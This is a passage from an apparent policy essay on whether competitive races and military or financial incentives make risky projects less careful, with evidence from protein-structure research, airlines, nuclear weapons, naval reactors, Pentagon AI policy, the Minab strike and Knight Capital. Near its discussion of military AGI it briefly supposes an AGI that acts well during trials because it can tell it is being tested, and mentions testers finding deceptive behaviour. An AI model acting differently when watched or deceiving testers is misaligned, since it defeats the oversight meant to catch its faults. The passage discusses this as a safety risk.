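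The estimated gap shrank by only about a tenth after allowing for protein size and complexity, which might make promising proteins harder to solve. A better check came from publicly funded consortia that had set out to map as many kinds of protein as possible. Their researchers had less to gain from being first, and published only 19% of their structures in journals, compared with 83% for the other laboratories.

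This comparison is unusually direct evidence on whether the type of developer matters. On the least promising proteins, the consortia and the other laboratories did work of similar quality. Quality fell faster at the other laboratories as proteins became more promising, and by the 90th percentile of promise it had fallen about 0.4 standard deviations more than at the consortia. The other laboratories also spent less time on promising proteins than on less promising ones, while the consortia spent slightly more.

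The consortia took about seven months on average to go from X-ray data to a deposited structure, compared with about 20 months for the other laboratories, partly because those laboratories usually wrote a paper as well. Judging caution by time alone would wrongly rank the other laboratories as more careful.

Nobody assigned scientists to the groups at random, and the consortia worked on smaller and simpler proteins. The quality of the consortia's work also fell somewhat as proteins became more promising, perhaps because they felt some competition too, or because those proteins were harder in ways that Hill and Stein couldn't measure. If the difference is real, it comes from what each group gained by winning, not who paid for the work. A government AGI project would resemble a consortium only if its sponsors didn't mind coming second.

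When Hill and Stein compared raced proteins directly with the rest, teams had finished the raced ones about five months sooner, but the quality was not significantly lower. This fits the theory badly. Hill and Stein attribute it to their measure of racing, which captures the rivals teams actually had rather than those they feared. That explanation is reasonable, but the case for lower quality still depends on indirect comparisons.

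In an experiment on the fear of competition, researchers asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, telling some that another team was probably working on it and others that probably nobody was. Those who expected a rival planned to finish in 11 months, and the others in 17. The difference in care was much smaller. Those who expected a rival scored only 3.4% lower on a list of planned checks, such as repeating key experiments. A survey of 8,237 researchers across ten fields gave broadly similar results. Only about one in ten of the structural biologists who received the questionnaire completed it, and some may not have wanted to admit that they would skip checks.

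The scientists were hurrying to avoid a fairly mild loss. Hill and Stein (2023) found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that teams that lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish, although their papers received about a fifth fewer citations. iSchools, an association of university information schools, reports that 877 structural biologists in a separate survey by Hill and Stein greatly overestimated both how likely they were to be beaten and how much it would harm them. AGI developers who make the same mistake, and also believe that the winner will take everything, will have a much stronger reason to rush.

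### Airlines with money trouble

Cutting corners is more dangerous in aviation than in structural biology, because poor maintenance can kill passengers. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each year's accidents with the previous year's profits, because accidents can themselves reduce profits. Less profitable airlines had more accidents, especially small and medium-sized ones. Low profits could make an airline less safe if it could not borrow enough to replace old aircraft, or if owners close to bankruptcy had little left to lose. Fardnia, Kaspereit and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern among 110 airlines in 26 countries.

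Studies before Rose's had found little connection between profitability and accidents, although they covered few airlines and accidents are rare. The Daily Universe's *BYU Study Finds Link Between Airline Profitability and Risk* (2012) describes work by Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University on 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007. Accident risk was highest when an airline was close to its profit target and fell as profits moved further above or below it, though the effect was very small. Managers may be most tempted to cut costs when a small saving will get them to the target. An AI company might likewise take the most risks when it can only just meet a release date, and fewer when it has no hope of meeting it.

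Khadivar, Murphy and Walker (2024), in *Reducing airline accident risk and saving lives*, linked airlines' accident rates to their corporate governance as well as their finances, and advised shareholders to choose qualified directors who are not too busy. This somewhat supports the view that AGI developers under similar pressure could differ in how careful they are.

Financial trouble and competition are different, since a monopoly can lose money and an airline with many rivals can do well. The end of airline price controls in the United States is a closer test of competition. Until 1978 a government board controlled fares and routes, so airlines competed mainly on service. Rose describes the concern after deregulation that airlines, now having to compete on price, might save money on safety, which passengers can't easily judge.

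Airline accident rates continued to fall after deregulation in 1978, despite fears that safety would decline, and even though new airlines entered the market and several old ones went bankrupt. Better aircraft may have concealed some harm from competition, but any such harm was too small to reverse the trend. Airlines could now set their own fares, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still decided how they had to maintain their aircraft and train their pilots. When safety rules are enforced, competitors can cut only the precautions that the rules don't require.

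### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA also had to approve the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Boeing built the aircraft to compete with Airbus, its only large rival. In 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its popular short-haul jet with more efficient engines, and the next year American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, placed a huge order with Airbus. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft, but it quickly decided to put larger engines on the 737, which would be cheaper and faster.

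The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down if the plane seemed to be climbing too steeply. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and the pilots' manual did not explain it. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings made the software push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

In September 2020, the transport committee of the US House of Representatives reported that pressure to compete with Airbus was one of the main problems, along with Boeing's faulty technical assumptions, its secrecy, and weak supervision by the FAA, which had let Boeing employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Commercial pressure was clearest in pilot training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines about $1 million off each aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator sessions, so it had a strong financial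 reason to present the new software as a minor change. Indonesian investigators of the first crash also found errors in maintenance and in the crew's response.

The case shows how competition can lead step by step to a fatal design, but not how often it does. People study the 737 MAX because it crashed. Airbus was in the same race, and its A320neo had no comparable disaster. Boeing had competed with Airbus for decades while building very safe aircraft. Boeing's engineers also misjudged how quickly pilots would react when the software went wrong, and they might have made that error even without a rival.

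### How far the evidence applies to AGI

The change in the biologists' plans is the finding most likely to apply to AGI, because it required only the belief that somebody else was working on the same thing, and AGI developers already believe that. It is much less certain that these developers would skip checks only to the same small extent, because they have more to gain than a biologist but also more to lose if the work is bad.

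Biologists and airlines also get more chances to correct their mistakes. Later teams solved many of the rushed proteins again and recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimate that this extra work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Airlines learn from repeated accidents, and BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* reports 915 of them in the years Madsen studied. If the first AGI causes an irreversible disaster, nobody will be able to redo the work. Developers can practise on weaker systems, but this helps only if those systems fail in the same ways as AGI would.

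Biologists and airlines also find it difficult to hide bad work, because the archive scores every protein and plane crashes become public. AI developers may be the only people who know about a fault in an unreleased model, and they may miss some faults themselves. Counts of reported problems can also mislead. Rose points out that safety-conscious airlines may report more of their near misses than careless ones do, and so look worse. Similarly, an AI company that searches hard for dangerous behaviour and publishes what it finds could look worse than a rival that never searches.

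Even an obvious failure may not stop a race. After the first 737 MAX crash, FAA staff estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the software. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash followed. The FAA could legally ground the aircraft and had decades of accident records. A regulator deciding whether to stop the first AGI would have no record of earlier AGI accidents, and would probably face a developer warning that a rival was about to overtake it.

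## How careful military projects have been

The safety records of armed forces are a more direct test than civil aviation of the claim that militaries are lax, and some of those records support the claim while others contradict it. Armed forces mostly regulate themselves, whereas Boeing and the airlines answer to a civilian regulator that can ground their aircraft. Over the past eighty years, armed forces have also run several technologies that could kill thousands of people by accident.

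### Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air

In 1942, physicists planning the American atomic bomb considered Edward Teller's suggestion that its heat might start fusion in the nitrogen of the air or the hydrogen of the sea and burn the whole planet. Robert Oppenheimer, who later headed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, travelled to Michigan to discuss it with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. Hans Bethe, who would lead the laboratory's theoretical division, doubted the idea at once. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, he found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations.

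A fusion reaction in the air could sustain itself only if the fusing nuclei heated the air faster than the air radiated energy away. Teller worked through the problem again with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin. They calculated that the air would always lose energy faster than it gained it, even at temperatures well above any that a fission bomb could produce, so the reaction would die out.

Much of this work was careful. The man who had raised the concern helped to test it, a sceptic looked for errors, and the final calculation allowed a generous margin. But everyone who checked it worked for the project. The report dates from 1946, a year after the first bomb test, and the government kept it secret until 1973. The report also recommended more work on the question, because the argument was complex and no experiment had tested it.

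It is uncertain whether the project ever set a limit on the risk it would accept. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* traces the only known figure to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl S. Buck, who had interviewed Compton. In her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people then alive, that risk equals an expected loss of about 7,000 lives. Bethe later denied that anybody had found such a probability, writing, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." If he was right, the project's leaders never had to decide whether the bomb was worth a small risk to everyone.

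Weapons scientists made a serious miscalculation in 1954. On 1 March, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that its designers expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would hardly react. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

The chance of such errors can matter more than the calculated risk. Suppose a team calculates a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, but calculations like this are wrong 1% of the time, and when they are wrong the true chance is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then about eleven in a million, nearly all of it from the possibility of error. AGI developers have no theory of their systems as reliable as nuclear physics was in 1942, so they would have to allow for a much higher rate of error.

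### Carrying on without a rival

Many scientists joined the project because they feared a German bomb, but Germany had decided against a large bomb programme in June 1942, mainly because it would take too long. The Americans learned this in late 1944, when an intelligence team found the papers of German physicists in Strasbourg. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, then left Los Alamos, but almost all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered on 7 May 1945, and the first bomb test followed ten weeks later.

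By then the purpose was to defeat Japan, which had no serious bomb programme. According to Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*, officials sometimes stressed the continuity between the early research and the later project because fear of the Nazis was easier to justify than the later stages. Competition can start a project that continues after the competitor drops out. A militarised AGI project might likewise continue even if its foreign rival turned out to be far behind. But continuing is not in itself careless, and the extra time could be spent on safety.

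Los Alamos kept doing dangerous experiments by hand after Japan agreed to surrender in August 1945. Days later, Harry Daghlian dropped a brick onto an experiment with a plutonium core and received a fatal dose of radiation. Nine months after that, Louis Slotin was holding a metal shell off the same core with a screwdriver when it slipped, and he died too. Nobody was racing the laboratory by then, so habits formed during the war explain Slotin's death better than competition does. After he died, the laboratory made its staff do such experiments by remote control.

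### Accidents with nuclear weapons

The US Department of Defense lists 32 serious accidents with its nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of the steps needed to explode, and a government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

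The political scientist Scott Sagan used this record to compare two theories of safety in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. The optimistic theory is that organisations can run dangerous technology almost without accidents if their leaders put safety first, build in backups and learn from errors. The pessimistic theory, from the sociologist Charles Perrow, is that accidents are bound to happen occasionally in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and whose failures spread too fast to stop.

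Sagan found that the history of American nuclear weapons fitted Perrow's theory better. On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an airbase in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm at other bases. At one in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

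Backups could create new dangers too. The Air Force kept a bomber circling near its radar base at Thule in Greenland so that, if headquarters lost contact with the base, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it. In January 1968 the bomber on duty crashed near the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If one had exploded, it could have destroyed the base, which would have looked like a Soviet attack.

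Sagan added an explanation based on careers and secrecy. Officers had reasons to hide near misses from their superiors, and units that did not hear about each other's errors could not learn from them. These problems make an organisation less able to prevent disaster even when its commanders care about doing so, and they could affect an AGI project with excellent intentions.

Thirty-two accidents without a nuclear explosion are too few to show whether good design or luck prevented one. If each accident had carried a 9% chance of a nuclear explosion, there would have been about a 5% chance of getting through all 32 without one.

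Cost also delayed safety improvements. In 1974, engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the safety of the weapons' electrical parts, urged the government to refit or retire many of the bombs and missiles that aircraft carried. The Air Force kept one of these missiles on its alert bombers until 1990. Removing it sooner would have meant paying for a replacement or leaving a gap in the force, and the generals were more certain of those consequences than of an accident.

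### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet germ-weapons programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that workers had removed a clogged exhaust filter and that the next shift started the machinery without it because nobody had recorded the removal in the logbook.

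The government blamed contaminated meat, and the security services took the hospital records. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Two years later the biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

The programme violated a treaty the Soviet Union had signed in 1972. Soviet officials believed that the United States was secretly violating it too, and they raced against an American programme that President Nixon had ended in 1969. Because the work was illegal, the laboratory could not admit outside inspectors or tell local doctors what they were treating. Ordinary secrecy limits who can review a project, but when staff must hide that the project exists, they also cannot warn the people it has harmed.

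### Rickover's reactors

The US Navy has the best safety record of any of these programmes. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran its reactor programme from the late 1940s until 1982, and its first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea in January 1955. The Navy has since operated reactors for more than 7,000 reactor-years and reports no reactor accident. If the true accident rate were above about one in 2,300 reactor-years, there would have been less than a 5% chance of having no accidents over that period.

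Rickover kept technical control of the reactors from design to disposal. He interviewed the officers who would run them, put his own representatives in the shipyards, and had ships' captains report problems directly to him. He had a full-size copy of the *Nautilus* reactor built on land in Idaho, and in 1953 it ran long enough to have driven a submarine across the Atlantic. He also held a post in the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, so an admiral who wanted a reactor sooner could not simply order him to hurry. In 1982 President Reagan gave Rickover's successors eight-year terms, long enough for a director to see the results of his decisions.

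These practices did not make the whole Navy careful. The submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people on board, probably after a pipe failed, and the loss of reactor power made it harder to surface. The Navy then introduced strict inspections of everything that keeps water out of a submarine, and it has lost no submarine that passed them.

### What separates the careful cases from the careless ones

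| Programme | Rival | Who could check it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric ignition, 1942–46 | Germany, which had no large programme | Sceptical colleagues within the project | Correct answer |
| US nuclear weapons, 1950–80 | Soviet Union | Laboratories that could warn but not give orders | 32 serious accidents, no nuclear explosion |
| Soviet germ weapons, 1979 | United States, which had stopped | Nobody outside | At least 66 deaths |
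| US naval reactors | Soviet Union, behind at first | Rickover's inspectors, a civilian agency and Congress | No reported reactor accident |
| Soviet naval reactors | United States, ahead at first | Few people outside the navy and its builders | Several fatal accidents |
| US Army reactor SL-1, 1961 | No direct rival | The same civilian agency as the US Navy | Three deaths |

Rivalry alone does not explain the differences. The US and Soviet navies were racing each other, but it was the Soviet submarine K-19 that lost its reactor coolant in 1961, and eight of its crew died within weeks. Another Soviet reactor exploded during refuelling in 1985 and killed ten people. The Soviet navy had hurried to build K-19 because it was behind, while the United States led by more than three years, so this comparison partly supports the view that a lead allows caution. The SL-1 accident is harder to explain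 that way, because the US Army had no competitor in developing this small reactor to power remote bases. The accident happened when an operator pulled a control rod too far out by hand.

All these projects kept secrets, so secrecy doesn't explain why some were more careful than others either. Rickover's reactor designs are still classified, but people outside his chain of command could examine his work and had the authority to object, whereas the neighbours of the Sverdlovsk laboratory did not know what it did.

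Independent review was not enough by itself, since the Atomic Energy Commission also oversaw SL-1. Investigators found that the reactor's control rods had been sticking for months and that responsibility for its safety was unclear. Rickover was clearly responsible for his reactors, knew how they worked, and stayed in his post for three decades. Leadership of this kind explains more of the contrast than the other factors do, although six cases chosen for their fame are not enough to prove it.

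Naval reactors also differ from AGI in who an accident would harm. A naval reactor is a few metres from the crew, and one bad accident could have closed foreign ports to every American nuclear ship, so safety served the Navy's own purposes. An AGI out of control would endanger its builders too, but that encourages care only if they believe it could happen.

### The Pentagon's rules for AI

The main American rule on military autonomy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and rigorous checks of hardware and software. It does not forbid any particular weapon, as the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told Breaking Defense and other reporters when the revision came out.

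The directive would cover little of an AGI project. It excludes cyber operations, unarmed vehicles and any system that is not a weapon. An AGI that planned campaigns, wrote software or broke into enemy networks could fall outside it entirely. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* adds that the directive lacks specific testing procedures for AI.

In a strategy memo of 9 January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). (The Trump administration calls his department the Department of War.) He tells his staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...". AI researchers use "alignment" for the match between what a system pursues and what its designers intend, but Hegseth does not define the word, and by "imperfect alignment" he may have meant little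 more than systems that don't quite do what users want.

In the terms of the inequality, Hegseth treats competitive pressure as greater than the benefit of further safety work, and he does so in advance, before anybody has estimated the danger of a particular system. The instructions that follow put this into practice:

- Suppliers should be able to get their newest models onto military networks within 30 days of public release, and this is to be a primary criterion in choosing them.
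- Officials should treat obstacles to testing and certification, data sharing and hiring as "blockers" to eliminate, and weigh risks "as if we were at war".
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in a statute.
- Contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use".

A critic quoted in Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the department measures success by how fast it adopts technology, not by reliability or performance. This is slightly overstated, because Hegseth also ordered measures of each system's effect on military missions. But he ordered no comparable measures of accidents or near misses, and having to report on speed every month will make people pay attention to it.

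President Trump took a more balanced position five months later, when he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. The memorandum also orders faster adoption, but it requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It gives officials 120 days to propose standard testing methods, calls for a test range, and makes research on controllability a priority. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system, which is close to what safety researchers want from an AGI.

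Nguyen and Horowitz, two former officials, assess the order in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks it requires both speed and safeguards. Horowitz sees more continuity with the Biden administration than change, but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out. Nguyen also points out that the order moves testing from a civilian standards body to the security agencies. Military testers can see classified uses that a civilian body cannot, but they answer to the officials who want the systems quickly. Rickover's civilian post helped him escape that arrangement.

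Trump also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed schedule for revision. As the deadline approached, the Washington Examiner's opinion article *Trump’s AI mandate* urged the Pentagon to build human control into the systems themselves instead of relying on definitions. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December. A clearer text would help, because people use terms such as "autonomous weapon" and "semi-autonomous weapon" interchangeably, which Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* warns could cause dangerous oversights.

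Congress may also limit how far the rules can be loosened. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would make the requirement for human judgment law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Barrier Removal Board could then no longer waive it. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command. Two months after Hegseth proposed the command, Pentagon guidance set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

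### The dispute with Anthropic

The "any lawful use" rule was central to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the company's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic sued after the Pentagon blacklisted it. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures in March 2026. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the blacklisting while it considered the case, and the blacklisting survived on appeal in September.

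The Pentagon had a serious argument that an army relying on a model during a war cannot let the supplier switch it off or change it without permission. Pirate Wires' *How the Military Is Using Palantir*, based on interviews with the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, and staff at the software company Palantir, links the dispute to an update that disabled AI systems at the Centers for Disease Control, the US public health agency. The incident made officials more worried about who controls the technology. Trump's June order therefore bans arrangements that let a company disable or secretly alter a system that troops rely on. Wanting reliable control of an AI is a form of caution, even if the officials also had other motives.

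The two limits were a separate issue from whether Anthropic could switch Claude off, since it could have kept them without that ability. They were an outside check on how the military used AI, and the Pentagon removed it. The June order tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, subject to temporary waivers. Suppliers now know they can lose their military business by insisting on limits, so the companies that remain will tend to be those that insist less. Nguyen thinks Congress should set the limits, because neither a company nor an executive branch interpreting the law for itself is a satisfactory judge.

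The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is only indirect evidence of how carefully a military project would build AGI. It was about what the military could do with a finished model, and the Pentagon did not ask Anthropic to test its models less. But if a militarised project treated its own engineers' objections the same way, it would lose the people most likely to find a serious fault.

### What China has disclosed

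Much less is public about China's military AI. In a December 2021 position paper for a United Nations arms conference, the Chinese government called for human control over weapons and prudence in the military use of AI. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. China has also supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons. But the definition it proposed in 2018 would exclude almost every weapon an army would buy, because it covered only weapons that nobody could stop once they had started and that could learn to exceed human expectations.

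China has published no equivalent of Directive 3000.09, and its armed forces openly plan for what they call "intelligentised" warfare. But when Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology read dozens of Chinese journal articles for a 2024 study, he found defence specialists concerned that AI systems were not yet trustworthy enough for war. The articles do not show whether commanders would delay a system because of this concern.

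Trump's June order nevertheless asserts, without giving evidence, that America's competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". Officials who believe this will feel more pressure to hurry, whether or not it is true. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers for the think tank RAND, includes opposing views on how to deal with uncertainty about rivals. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when neither country knows what the other has, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage replies that speed itself is the danger because rivals cut corners. Kreps's proposal requires both speed and openness, and armed forces are better at moving fast than at being open.

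### Maven and the school at Minab

The United States has already used AI in war on a very large scale. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted messages into one picture of the battlefield. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the system also suggests which unit should strike a target and with which weapons. Planning a strike can now take minutes instead of hours or days. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, and 13,000 within a month.

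On the first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) puts the toll at more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian officials counted 168 dead, about 110 of them children, according to NDTV. President Trump said on 7 March that Iran had done it. ProPublica reports that the next day the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking beside the school.

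The building had once belonged to an Iranian naval base. In 2019, an American analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in an intelligence tool, but the tool was not linked to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites the Los Angeles Times and the New York Times, reports that officials reviewed the building several times using seven-year-old imagery and did not correct the database. More recent satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance.

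Accounts differ on the AI's part in the Iran school strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quotes sources who blame people and outdated information. According to Torpey's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that over-reliance on AI was one of a series of preventable failures. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September 2026. Louis Mosley, Palantir's head for the UK and Europe, told an interviewer that Maven had been "instrumental" in the war but that others were responsible for how its output was used.

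These accounts are partly compatible. If the database wrongly listed the school as a naval building, Maven could have processed the entry as designed. The pace of the strikes could then have left people too little time to question the entry, or made them too confident to do so. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, although staff had probably prepared many of them beforehand. AI might also have prevented the strike if somebody had used it to compare old and new images of the site. Semafor could not establish whether anyone asked for such a comparison.

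Maven's accuracy at recognising objects is a separate problem from the one at Minab, which was knowing who was inside a building rather than recognising it. Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 put Maven's accuracy at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, and below 30% in bad weather, according to Air Force Times.

The Pentagon could settle much of the dispute by publishing the findings of the investigation it began in March. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the Pentagon delayed a related intelligence review. 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) reports that the administration was still silent at the start of July. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded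 the findings that month. The Pentagon had still not released them in late November. The Next Web reported in June that even Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, whose Claude model Maven was running during the war, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

The United States had been better prepared for such errors a few years earlier. According to Lawfare, the Biden administration adopted a plan in 2022 to reduce civilian harm, including by using AI, and hired about 166 people to carry it out. Former officials told ProPublica that the military has since departed from those norms. The same armed forces therefore became less careful under different leaders. This fits the lesson of Rickover's reactors better than the idea that militaries have a fixed character.

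### How far a war is evidence about AGI

Using AI in war is different from developing AGI. At Minab, the military used software that companies had built and trained, and the fatal error was a factual mistake about a building. An AGI developer has to decide how to train a system, how to look for hidden faults and whether to release it. The Pentagon has little experience making these decisions for the most advanced models because, as Nguyen puts it, the government is a large customer for a technology it "cannot replicate".

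The Iran war is still some evidence about how a military AGI project would behave. A tester's report of deceptive behaviour could sit in the wrong database for seven years as easily as any other warning. An organisation that keeps its findings secret also makes it harder for others to learn from its failures. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the military uses its targeting systems mainly to produce as many potential targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Officials who think this way might judge an AGI project by how soon it delivered.

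The evidence is weakest on how much armed forces fear a disaster that would harm them. The Minab strike killed foreign children and put no American commander in danger, so it is a poor guide to how the same commanders would treat a machine that might turn on them. Naval reactors are a better comparison because they could harm the navy's own crews, but Rickover could test a complete reactor in the Idaho desert, knowing that the damage from a failure would probably stay there. A capable enough AGI might behave well throughout such a trial because it could tell it was being tested.

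## How careful finance-driven projects have been

Unlike an army, a trading firm can go bankrupt, which gives its owners a reason to avoid disasters. But limited liability caps what they can lose, so they may want to take risks when other people would bear the remaining losses.

### When a bad bet is good for the owners

Suppose a trading firm has $1 billion from its owners and $9 billion from lenders. It can make a bet with an even chance of gaining $2 billion or losing $4 billion.

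| Outcome | Firm as a whole | Owners | Lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win (50%) | +$2 billion | +$2 billion | No change |
| Lose (50%) | −$4 billion | −$1 billion | −$3 billion |
| Average | −$1 billion | +$0.5 billion | −$1.5 billion |

The bet loses money on average, but the owners want to make it because the lenders would bear three-quarters of the loss. If the owners had put in $3 billion, they would expect to lose $500 million and would refuse. Lenders know that owners have this incentive, so they can charge more interest or limit what the firm may do. Strangers whom a firm's AGI might harm have no such bargaining power.

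Good historical evidence shows that liability changes how much risk people take. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, in *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), studied bankers in New England between 1867 and 1880, when new laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors. The laws applied only to later marriages, so bankers who married after they passed had less to lose than those who married before. Their banks borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. The effect was strongest when the wife was rich, which is hard to explain by supposing that reckless men happened to marry later.

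A bankrupt firm's owners also lose the profits it would have made in later years. If the trading firm in the example expected to earn another $2 billion, losing the bet would cost its owners $3 billion in all, and they would turn it down. Competition tends to reduce future profits, so it could make firms more willing to gamble.

### Whether competition makes banks take more risk

Economists have tested this idea on banks for decades. Michael Keeley's *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) offered it as an explanation for the rise in American bank failures in the 1980s, after banks had lost much of their protection from competition. He found that large banks with more market power held more capital and paid lower interest to big uninsured depositors, who evidently thought them safer.

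Boyd and De Nicoló (2005) argued the opposite. A bank with few competitors charges higher interest, so its borrowers need bigger profits to repay their loans, and they take more risks and default more often. Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010) put both effects into one model. Cheaper loans make defaults rarer but leave a bank with less income to cover the defaults that still happen. In the model, the first few new competitors usually make banks safer and later ones make them riskier.

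The evidence on whether competition makes banks less safe is mixed. Schaeck, Cihak and Wolfe (2009) compared 45 countries and found fewer banking crises where competition was stronger. Akins and colleagues (2016) found that American banks facing less competition were more likely to fail in the financial crisis that began in 2007. But Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022) found the reverse in the nineteenth-century United States. The law then required twice as much capital to open a bank in a town of more than 6,000 people. Banks in towns just below that size, where new competitors could enter more cheaply, lent more, took more risks and failed more often.

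The nineteenth-century study gives the clearest evidence of cause and effect, because a town with 5,900 people is much like one with 6,100. It also tests the mechanism most relevant to AGI, the loss of future profits to competition, because AI companies have such profits to lose. Competition can also make banks safer by lowering the interest their borrowers pay, but AI companies have no obvious equivalent. The bank research is therefore somewhat more worrying for AGI than its mixed results suggest.

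### How Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes

In 2012 Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, both for itself and for its customers. On 1 August a software error made it buy and sell shares uncontrollably for 45 minutes, and it lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, set out the causes in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013):

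1. The New York Stock Exchange was starting a new programme for small investors that day. Knight wrote new code for its router, the system that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges.
2. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers.
3. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that told Power Peg when an order was complete. It did not test Power Peg again.
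4. In late July 2012 a technician installed the new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked the work.
5. When customers' orders reached the eighth server, the switch turned on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it could no longer tell when to stop.

Knight made 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 small orders. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but staff did not usually read such messages. Once the trouble began, staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused those servers to malfunction too.

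Several simple checks could have prevented this. A second technician could have compared the eight servers, or a program could have compared the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but reaching the limit did not stop the trading. The limit wasn't shown on the screen that managers used to monitor risk, so they had to remember it.

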